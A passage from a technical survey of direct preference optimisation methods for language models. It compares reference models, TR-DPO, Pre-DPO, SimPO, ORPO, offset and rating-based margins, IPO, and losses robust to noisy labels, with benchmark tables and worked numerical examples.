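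If staying near the SFT model limits the policy, a better model might make a better reference. Liu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct as references. The models' own win rates were 20.55 and 34.40, respectively. The table shows the best result over all values of β.

| Policy | Own SFT copy | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
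| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two need to be compatible, perhaps through similar architectures or pretraining data. A shared token vocabulary was not necessary, because Llama 3 and Tülu 2 split text into tokens differently. With a suitable reference, the best β rose to 1.0, probably because staying close to a good model helps.

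This is weak evidence for a rule about similarity, because it comes from four combinations and Tülu 2 gained only 0.7 points from the Llama reference. The Mistral policy gained more, but still scored just below the reference itself. It may have learned mostly from the reference's probabilities, in which case a developer who already has the stronger reference model could use it instead.

In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) later found that the choice of reference made little difference. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters against seven references from five families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and divided log-probabilities by response length. Six of the seven references gave similar results. They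 conclude that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent and that nearly all of the training signal comes from the pairs.

They also combined all seven references. On SafeRLHF every combination did worse than those six single references, and on UltraFeedback only one did better. Several combined runs on UltraFeedback failed because the gradients became invalid numbers.

The experiment does not refute Liu and colleagues, because Wu and Echarghaoui measured only how often the trained policy ranked test pairs correctly. In the Mistral results, that measure kept rising after answer quality had begun to fall. One pass over 5,000 pairs also takes only 100 to 200 training steps at their batch sizes, so the references had little time to make a difference.

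### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues let the reference follow the policy, in a method called TR-DPO (the letters stand for "trust region"). It has two versions. The soft update averages the parameters of the two models after every step:

π_ref ← α π_θ + (1 − α) π_ref

The hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy every τ steps. For Pythia models, Gorbatovski and colleagues used α = 0.6 or τ = 512, and for Llama 3 8B they used α = 0.8 or τ = 32.

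Updating the reference model during training was meant to address a problem that appears late in training. As margins grow, each pair's weight in the gradient approaches zero and the loss flattens. If the probabilities of both responses have started to fall by then, training can no longer easily reverse the decline. A hard update sets Δ_ref equal to Δ_θ, which returns every pair's weight to 0.5. In the worked pair from the derivation, a hard update at a margin of 0.5 would reset the margin to zero and the loss to its starting value without changing the policy.

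The soft update keeps the reference even closer to the policy. If the policy moves at a steady rate and α is 0.6, the reference is only two-thirds of a step behind. All the weights then stay close to 0.5, and β does much less to limit the total distance from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could make a model degenerate, so the soft update's good results are rather surprising.

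Both the soft and hard updates outperformed ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B. When training started from a pretrained model fine-tuned on chat data with SFT, ordinary DPO had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 18.2 per cent, compared with 27.3 for the soft update and 27.7 for the hard one. When it started from Meta's Instruct model, the figures were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper whose set-up they had replicated, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two training runs.

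The gains were smaller with Pythia, for which they trained the DPO baselines themselves. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with DPO on 500 prompts for each combination of three model sizes, two tasks and two update rules. TR-DPO won more comparisons than it lost in eight of the twelve cases. With that many prompts, a lead of less than about 8 percentage points could be due to chance, and most of the leads were smaller than that. At 6.9 billion parameters, TR-DPO with the soft update lost to DPO on both tasks.

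Some evidence suggests that the method reduces the damage from drift. In a small artificial problem, DPO moved probability to sequences missing from the data, much as in the example with responses A, B and C, while TR-DPO reduced the probability of such sequences. For Pythia 2.8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted GPT-4's quality ratings against the KL divergence from the original SFT model. At high divergence, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher than DPO's, and lowering β in ordinary DPO did not raise its ratings to the same level. The ratings covered answers to only 150 provocative prompts.

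The update interval has to suit the length of the run. One pass over UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes 500 steps, so the default interval of 512 in TRL, a widely used training library, would never trigger an update. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the library's guide to DPO, each update moves the reference only 60 per cent of the way to the policy by default. These defaults combine the two published rules without matching either; setting the interval to 1 gives the soft update, and setting the mixing coefficient to 1 gives the hard one.

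### A reference already trained on the preferences

Pre-DPO trains the model twice on the same pairs:

1. Train the SFT model with DPO, or with a loss that needs no reference, such as SimPO.
2. Freeze the result as the "guiding" reference.
3. Return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO against the guiding reference.

Only the model from the last step is kept. In that step, pairs that the first run learned well have a large Δ_ref and therefore a high weight from the start, while pairs it failed to learn have a lower weight. This helps if the hard pairs are mostly mislabelled. If they are correctly labelled but difficult, the second run gives them too little weight. Any mistakes that the first run learned with confidence also have more influence.

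Pan and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate for each method. The table gives their length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base, after SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base, after SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
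| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain was 2.5 points, and Arena-Hard scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. Answers were only slightly longer on average. Because Pre-DPO needs a second training run, Pan and colleagues also gave ordinary DPO two passes over the data. The two Llama models then reached win rates of 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 under Pre-DPO, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

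Individual gains are less certain. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.8 points for win rates on this benchmark, so a difference of one or two points may be noise. When Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a Qwen 2.5 3B model on each, Pre-DPO gained 2.3 points with one half and 0.2 with the other. Liu and colleagues had tried the same idea in 2024 with their best Mistral model as the reference. The win rate rose from the reference's 16.24 to 16.75 at β = 1.0, but fell below 16.24 at the other four values of β. Pre-DPO also tends to need a higher β than DPO, so the value used in the first run may be too low.

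TR-DPO makes the weights on training examples more equal and Pre-DPO makes them less equal, yet both reportedly improve on DPO, so better weighting cannot be the whole explanation. Both methods also let the policy move further from the SFT model without a large penalty, which may matter as much.

### Storing the reference's log-probabilities

If the reference and the data are fixed, the reference's log-probability for each response never changes. The developer can run the reference over the dataset once, store two log-probabilities per pair and remove the reference from memory before training. For 260,000 pairs, these take up about 2 megabytes.

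The memory saved is the size of the reference's weights, which at 2 bytes per parameter is 16 GB for an 8B model and 140 GB for a 70B model. When the reference is the same size as the policy, this is a modest share of total training memory, because training also stores the policy's gradients and optimiser values. The estimates for DPO and SFT in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* imply a saving of about a tenth. The share is much larger for a small policy with a 70B reference. With adapters there may be nothing to save, because the frozen weights under the adapter can act as the reference.

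Storing the reference model's log-probabilities can also save time, because they do not depend on β or the learning rate, so one set serves a whole series of tuning runs. Testing five values of β with three passes each would otherwise mean running the reference model over the data 15 times. But the stored values are valid only for exactly the same text. If the developer changes the prompt format or the length at which long responses are cut off, they must run the reference model again.

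TRL can compute and store the reference model's log-probabilities before training, but this option is off by default. According to Hugging Face, it does not work if the reference is updated during training, if the dataset is streamed rather than loaded in full, or if a memory-saving add-on called Liger Kernel is used. The first restriction is unavoidable because the stored values would be out of date after every update, while the other two are limits of the software. The values also cannot be stored in advance for responses that the policy writes during training.

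### Which reference to use

A frozen copy of the SFT model is the best starting point. It needs no extra training run, its log-probabilities can be stored, and the margin is measured against the same model throughout training. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the Mistral model's score by 2.2 points, about as much as Pre-DPO typically does, so it makes sense to tune β before trying another reference. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first is worth considering if the SFT model assigns them very low probability and they are good enough to imitate.

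TR-DPO suits a developer who sees quality fall as the policy drifts and has enough memory for both models. The developer should measure the KL divergence from the original SFT model separately, because the logged margin resets at each hard update. Pre-DPO has more consistent results against baselines that its developers trained themselves, and its guiding reference is frozen, so the reference log-probabilities can still be computed once and stored. However, it requires a second training run with its own tuning. A stronger outside model is the hardest choice to justify, unless it is closely related to the policy and too large to use instead of the policy.

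## Scoring responses by length, margin or without a reference

DPO's implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses have more terms in the sum. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in a chosen response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 100. The log-ratios are then 4 and 1, and at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.3. The loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.554, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the score were the average log-ratio per token, both responses would score the same and the margin would be zero.

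If the chosen response were the shorter one, the same change would give a margin of −0.3 and raise the loss. The effect would roughly cancel in a dataset where the longer response is rejected as often as it is chosen. But judges tend to favour length, so in most datasets the longer response is chosen more often.

### How much longer the answers become

A small difference in length between chosen and rejected responses can make a model's answers much longer after DPO. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF dialogues and Reddit summaries. The chosen dialogue replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, while the gap between chosen and rejected summaries was under 3 tokens. After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of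 β gave longer answers.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues measured how well length predicts the implicit reward. Length had little or no relationship with the reward on responses from the dataset, but it explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers. This suggests that balancing lengths in the dataset may not be enough, because the bias appears mainly on text outside it.

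In the dialogue task, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at that point. Further training increased only the length and the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly exploits GPT-4's preference for long answers and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

Even so, the measured gains from DPO can still be real. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for four models before and after DPO, and the table gives the changes.

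| Starting model | Change in answer length | Gain in raw win rate (points) | Gain in length-controlled win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base, after SFT | +62% | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +8% | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, after SFT | +46% | 10.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −2% | 12.6 | 14.3 |

Correcting for length removed almost none of the gain, even for the two models whose answers grew by about half or more. Length therefore does not explain these win rates, though longer answers can still annoy users and cost the developer more.

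### Penalising length

One remedy is to subtract α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α sets the strength of the penalty. Repeating the DPO derivation with this objective gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x) + α|y|

and, after substitution into the Bradley-Terry model, the loss

L = −E[log σ(margin + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)]

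The added term discourages length, although it looks like a bonus for it. It attributes part of the judge's preference to length, so the policy has to account for less of that preference. At the start of training the margin is zero. If α = 0.01 and the 400-token response was chosen over the 100-token one, the added term is 3 and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the short response was chosen, the weight is 0.95. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the judge preferred the shorter response.

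With the penalty, answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length. At the same β, the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Each run had only 256 test prompts, so the tests could have missed a loss of a few points. It is fairer to compare runs with equally long answers. Low-β runs with the penalty matched the length of plain DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20 per cent higher for dialogue and 15 per cent higher for summaries. Raising β also shortens answers, but it limits everything else the policy could learn.

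### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference and divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

L = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − (β/|y_l|) log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

This also evens out the gradients. A summed log-probability contributes one gradient term per token, so a long response can dominate the update in plain DPO.

β has to be much larger than in plain DPO. For two responses of 200 tokens, β = 20 with averages gives the same margin as β = 0.1 with sums. For two responses of 50 tokens, β = 20 is equivalent to 0.4, so a single setting holds short responses closer to the reference than long ones.

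The effect of length normalisation depends on the data. When Meng and colleagues trained the Mistral SFT model on UltraFeedback, where chosen responses tend to be longer, normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 per cent. For Mistral Instruct, they used pairs written by the model itself, in which chosen and rejected responses were of similar length, and normalisation lowered the win rate from 26.8 to 21.7 per cent. A developer should therefore compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before adopting it. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss computes the likelihood of a response so that extra length counts for less. It reports outputs 10 to 40 per cent shorter, with better performance.

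### SimPO

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, averages over tokens and also drops the reference. Its score is β times the policy's own average log-probability, and the loss includes a target margin γ by which the chosen response should win:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)]

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one, with β = 2 and a target margin of γ = 1. The scores are −1.6 and −2.0, a difference of 0.4. Subtracting γ leaves −0.6, and the loss is −log σ(−0.6), or 1.04. Without γ the loss would be 0.51. The margin also raises the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.40 to 0.65, so training pushes harder to separate two responses that the policy already ranks correctly. The difference in scores reaches γ when the averages are γ/β = 0.5 apart, for example at −0.8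 and −1.3. The loss keeps falling if the gap widens further.

The argument for removing the reference is that the trained model generates text using only its own probabilities. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the model still assigned the rejected response a higher likelihood per token in almost half the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

DPO already has something like a target margin, because its loss compares the policy's gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, Δ_θ, with the reference's gap, Δ_ref. The term βΔ_ref acts like γ, but its value differs from pair to pair. SimPO replaces it with one constant for the whole dataset. This may be why adding γ to ordinary DPO did not help: the score went from 15.1 to 15.2 for the Mistral SFT model and from 26.8 to 23.0 for Mistral Instruct.

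Meng and colleagues compared the two losses on the same four models. Win rates are length-controlled.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Length of SimPO answers relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base, after SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | +26% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | +21% |
| Llama 3 8B Base, after SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | +13% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | −3% |

SimPO won in every setting, by more than the standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points would explain. However, its hyperparameter search covered 12 combinations of β and γ, while DPO's covered three values of β. In the Pre-DPO experiments, where Pan and colleagues tuned both methods, SimPO was ahead on two models and slightly behind on two others. SimPO's advantage also shrank when a stronger reward model labelled the Llama 3 Instruct pairs. The two methods then had the same raw win rate, 47.5 per cent, and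 SimPO led only after length control.

Even with averaging, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings. Averaging stops the loss from favouring length itself, but the policy can still learn from the data that detailed answers are preferred. Removing the averaging did more harm than removing the target margin. For the Mistral SFT model, the win rate fell to 16.8% without the margin (γ = 0) and to 11.9% without averaging, which also led to long, repetitive outputs.

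### What SimPO saves and what it risks

SimPO cut the training time of the Llama 3 SFT model by about 20 per cent and peak memory by about 10 per cent compared with DPO, using eight H100 processors. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can match SimPO's peak memory by running the reference model separately, for example when the developer stores that model's log-probabilities in advance.

SimPO's loss does not include the SFT model, so the policy risks drifting away from it. Average log-probabilities of −2.8 and −3.0 give the same loss as −0.8 and −1.0, even though both responses are much less likely in the first case. DPO has a similar weakness. SimPO relies on a low learning rate and varied data to limit drift, and with both in place the measured KL divergence stayed fairly small.

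With a higher learning rate, Llama 3 8B Instruct forgot a good deal. After the first SimPO models came out, users reported that they did worse on knowledge and mathematics. Meng and colleagues then trained the model again at several learning rates:

| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
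| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The published model was the one trained at 10⁻⁶, which reached a win rate of 53.7 but lost 21 points on GSM8K. These results fit the warning in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. But the lack of a reference model is not the whole cause, because DPO uses one and also lowered GSM8K scores in most of the settings. Google's Gemma 2 9B kept its GSM8K and MMLU scores at every learning rate tested, and with SimPO it rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena.

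An SFT term on the chosen response can replace the reference as an anchor. Adding this term to SimPO raised the Llama model's GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 under a different test protocol, but lowered its length-controlled win rate from 53.7 to 41.4.

### ORPO

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, makes the SFT term the main part of the loss. It starts from a pretrained model and teaches imitation and preference in a single run. Let p be the exponential of a response's average log-probability, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The odds are p / (1 − p), and the loss is

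L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · (−log σ(log(odds(y_w) / odds(y_l))))

The SFT term trains only on the chosen response. For the pair with average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0, p is 0.449 and 0.368, so the odds are 0.816 and 0.582. Their ratio is 1.40, and the preference term is 0.54. At λ = 0.1, this adds only 0.05 to an SFT loss of 0.8 per token. ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning, with a small correction that penalises rejected responses, which ordinary SFT does not do.

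In the gradient of the preference term, each response's contribution is multiplied by 1 / (1 − p), which is largest for text to which the model already assigns a high probability. This factor is 1.8 for the chosen response here and 1.6 for the rejected one, and it would be 10 at p = 0.9. A second factor, 1 / (1 + odds ratio), shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, much like the weight in DPO.

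Hong and colleagues trained three pretrained models on UltraFeedback with λ between 0.1 and 0.25. Phi-2 trained this way won 6.4 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, against 0.8 per cent after SFT and DPO. Their best Mistral model won 12.2 per cent and Zephyr won 11.0, but the standard errors were about 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance. Their own DPO baselines were weak, and they could not evaluate the outputs of the Llama 2 model trained with SFT and then DPO.

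Meng and colleagues started all methods from the same SFT models and found that ORPO had lower win rates than DPO but did better on mathematics.

| Starting model | ORPO win rate | GSM8K before | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, SimPO | GSM8K, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base, after SFT | 14.7 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, after SFT | 12.2 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
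| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.5 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage, but it gave better results when started from SFT models than from pretrained ones. Its SFT term makes it poorly suited to data whose chosen responses are better than the rejected ones but not good in themselves.

### Margins that follow the size of the preference

SimPO's γ is the same for every pair, however far apart the two responses were in the judge's scores. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make the required margin depend on the scores:

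L_ODPO = −E[log σ(margin − Δ)], with Δ = α · f(score(y_w) − score(y_l))

Any increasing function can serve as f, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. If Gumbel noise is added to each implicit reward, σ(margin − Δ) is the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward exceeds the rejected response's by more than Δ.

In the example of why ice floats, the AI judge's average scores were 4.75 for response A, 4.25 for B and 2.50 for D. With α = 1 and the raw score difference as f, the offset is 0.5 for A over B and 2.25 for A over D. At the start of training the weights are 0.62 and 0.90, whereas DPO gives both pairs 0.5. Each pair keeps a substantial weight until its margin passes its offset.

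Amini and colleagues first repeated the DPO paper's film review task, with 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs. They plotted every run's reward against its KL divergence and identified the Pareto front, the runs that no other run beats on both measures. The offset version supplied 100, 66 and 100 per cent of the runs on the front. In a similar task that steered a model away from toxic text, it supplied 100, 100 and 57 per cent. Both tasks favour the method, because the classifier that set the offsets also measured the result. In summarisation, a harder test with offsets from human quality scores, the offset version had a higher average win rate than DPO.

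### Guarantees for rating gaps

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive nearly the same loss differently. They add the judge's rating to the reward in the RLHF objective, weighted by β/β₁, and repeat the DPO derivation. In the resulting loss, RDPO, the margin has to exceed β/β₁ times the rating gap, as in the offset loss with α = β/β₁. A small β₁ means high trust in the ratings.

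Their contribution is a guarantee. For DPO, a known bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to √(C · E_DPO), where C measures how well the data cover the possible responses and

E_DPO = c · R² · e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / N

Here R is the largest possible reward, N the number of pairs, |Π| the number of policies under consideration, δ the chance that the bound fails, and c a constant. RDPO's bound replaces E_DPO with the smaller of E_DPO and E_rating, where E_rating is the average squared error of the rating gaps. It is therefore better than DPO's bound when the ratings are accurate, and never worse. The improvement could be large, since e^(4R) is about 163,000 at R = 3. But these are worst-case bounds, and DPO may perform better than its bound suggests.

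The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in a pair be independent samples from one policy, and that the set of policies include the optimum for every bounded reward. It also requires setting β₁ to β · E_rating / E_DPO, which means knowing how wrong the ratings are. The bound then applies to an objective with a KL coefficient of ββ₁/(β + β₁), not β. When β and β₁ are both 0.1, the policy may drift as if β were 0.05.

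A second loss, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(margin) + (rating gap − margin)² / (2V)

V is the variance of the ratings' errors. The squared term grows when the margin overshoots the rating gap, so the margin has a finite target. The bound for ML-RDPO avoids the exponential dependence on R, but only if the errors are Gaussian and independent of the preference labels. In UltraFeedback, the dataset that Viano and colleagues used, the labels and ratings come from the same scores, so the independence condition fails. ML-RDPO is attractive in practice because it can use pairs without ratings. It still did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

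The experiments used two benchmarks and three SFT models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. RDPO was the best of the methods compared in three of the six combinations and second or third in the others. But most methods ran at β = 0.1 without tuning, and an untuned β can lower DPO's score by a couple of points. The robustness claim has more direct support. When 10 or 30 per cent of the training pairs had their two ratings swapped, RDPO's performance hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10 but got worse quickly at β₁ = 1/40. A developer who doubts the ratings should therefore start with a larger β₁.

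### Why β and γ are hard to tune

A developer who uses SimPO because they lack ratings, or lack the memory for a reference model, still has to choose its two coefficients, β and γ. Good values vary widely. Meng and colleagues used β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4 for Llama 3 Instruct, but β = 10 and γ = 3 for the same model after relabelling its training data.

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that part of the difficulty is that β does two things at once. Leaving γ aside, the gradient on a pair is proportional to β · σ(−βd), where d is the difference between the two average log-probabilities. Raising β from 5 to 10 increases this factor from 4.6 to 9.9 for a wrongly ranked pair with d = −0.5, but cuts it from 0.38 to 0.07 for a well-separated pair with d = 0.5. A higher β concentrates training on mistakes and gives almost no weight to pairs that are already well separated. Whether this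 helps depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset has.

Fan and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on data with small and large reward gaps. On the small-gap data, with β = 2, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2 to 49.5 per cent. On the large-gap data, with β = 10, the same change lowered the win rate slightly, from 31.5 to 30.2 per cent. They conclude that results on small-gap data are more sensitive to γ, but the different values of β may explain much of the contrast. To reach SimPO's target margin, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have to differ by γ/β. At γ = 6, this difference is 0.6 for the large-gap data and 3 for the small-gap data, and a difference of 3 would make the typical chosen token about 20 times as probable as the typical rejected one.

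Their alternative, ξ-DPO, has one coefficient. It divides the difference between the averages by the size of their sum:

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

where a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. β would multiply both the top and the bottom, so it cancels, and m always lies between −1 and 1. For averages of −0.8 and −1.0, m is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. The loss is the squared distance from m to a target ξ, with almost no gradient once m exceeds ξ. Without that cut-off, training pulls well-separated pairs back together, and the Llama model's length-controlled win rate fell from 57.5 to 21.7.

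The developer computes m for every pair with the starting model and sets ξ to a high percentile of those values. Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile if a strong reward model labelled the data, and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. On four datasets, this gave ξ values from 0.28 to 0.9, and ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in length-controlled win rate.

Lowering the percentile from 95 to 90, or from 99.9 to 97, reduced the score by about 1 point at most. The best result was at the top of the recommended range for both kinds of data. Because the tests stayed within those ranges, they do not show what happens if a developer misjudges the kind of data and so uses the wrong percentile. The rule gives a sensible first value for ξ, but a developer with new data should still try a few others.

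## Losses for certain, noisy, tied or unpaired labels

The losses described so far need pairs in which one response is clearly better. Real feedback often includes wrong labels and equally good responses, and users of a chat product usually rate one response at a time. Even perfect labels cause a problem, because no finite reward margin minimises the DPO loss on them.

### Labels that always agree

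The DPO margin on a pair is βh, where h is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. If a share p of judges would pick the chosen response, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the margin is ln(p / (1 − p)). If all the judges agree, this margin is infinite, so the best h is infinite whatever the value of β. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, and β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

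Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO removes an important source of regularisation, the separate reward model used in RLHF.

IPO replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with a probability. The policy maximises the chance that its response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always matters. Suppose the comparison policy writes the two responses equally often and the chosen one always wins. Counting a response against itself as half a win, the chosen response wins 75 per cent of the time and the rejected one 25 per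 cent. The best h is the difference divided by β, which is 0.5/β, or 5 at β = 0.1. The IPO loss is the squared distance from this target:

L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2β))²]

If h rises above 5, the loss pushes it back down towards 5. When judges disagree, opposite labels give opposite targets, and the loss is lowest at their weighted average, h = (p − 0.5)/β, where p is the probability that a judge prefers the first response.

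| Share of judges who agree | Best h under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best h under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.0 |

The same β therefore holds the policy much more tightly under IPO, so a developer who switches from DPO has to tune it again.

IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it also avoided the overfitting that DPO showed in a small artificial experiment. Its weakness is that it gives every labelled pair the same target. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this strengthens the training signal on nearly equal pairs and weakens it on pairs with a clear winner. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO limits only the ratio between the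 two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can still fall a long way, as they can under DPO.

In practice, training stops long before any margin becomes infinite. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so progress slows sharply. In a simplified calculation for one pair and plain gradient descent, moving the margin from 2 to 4 takes about six times as long as moving it from 0 to 2, and moving it from 4 to 6 takes about 42 times as long. A short run therefore limits drift, which β would not do at the optimum. β still matters in such runs, since changing it strongly affected both models in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

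The objection is more serious for long training runs on labels that are easy to predict, such as when each pair has one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, and the two models have recognisable styles.

To reduce over-optimisation in DPO, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them to favour responses on which the policies agree (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*). For policies with a separate score for every response, their guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, whereas DPO's requires coverage of every policy.

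### Labels that are sometimes wrong

The simplest model of labelling errors assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite one. With u for the margin, the loss is

L_cons = −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u)

At ε = 0.1, the conservative DPO loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. The pair's weight in the gradient is the DPO weight minus ε, so it starts at 0.4, reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and turns negative beyond it. Conservative DPO therefore also sets a finite target margin for pairs whose labels are certain.

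Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that the conservative DPO loss is biased. Suppose judges would always pick the same response, but 10 per cent of the recorded labels are wrong. The ordinary DPO loss, averaged over many such labels, is lowest at a margin of 2.2. Conservative DPO adds another 10 per cent of doubt to these already noisy labels, so its average loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.5.

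Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

L_robust = [−(1 − ε) log σ(u) + ε log σ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

At a margin of 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.474 with the correct label and 0.974 with the wrong one. At ε = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.412 and 1.037 respectively. If 10% of labels are wrong, the robust loss averages 0.474, exactly the DPO loss on clean labels, whereas ordinary DPO averages 0.524.

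Robust DPO weights each pair by the DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.1 the weight never falls below 0.125. Training therefore updates more strongly on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on the correct labels outnumbering them. On a single pair that the policy has memorised, the robust loss can fall without limit, so early stopping matters even more than in ordinary DPO. Robust DPO also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

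The proof that the loss is unbiased also shows what happens if the assumed rate ε is wrong. If the true rate is e, the average loss is

clean DPO loss + (e − ε)/(1 − 2ε) · u

when judges would always pick the same response. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, some of the bias remains and the best margin is 1.9. That is closer to the clean result than the 1.4 of ordinary DPO. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, the extra term rewards a larger margin, and the loss has no lower limit. A guess that is too low is therefore safer than one that is too high. The formula breaks down at ε = 0.5, where the labels carry no information, and Hugging Face's TRL library accepts only values below that.

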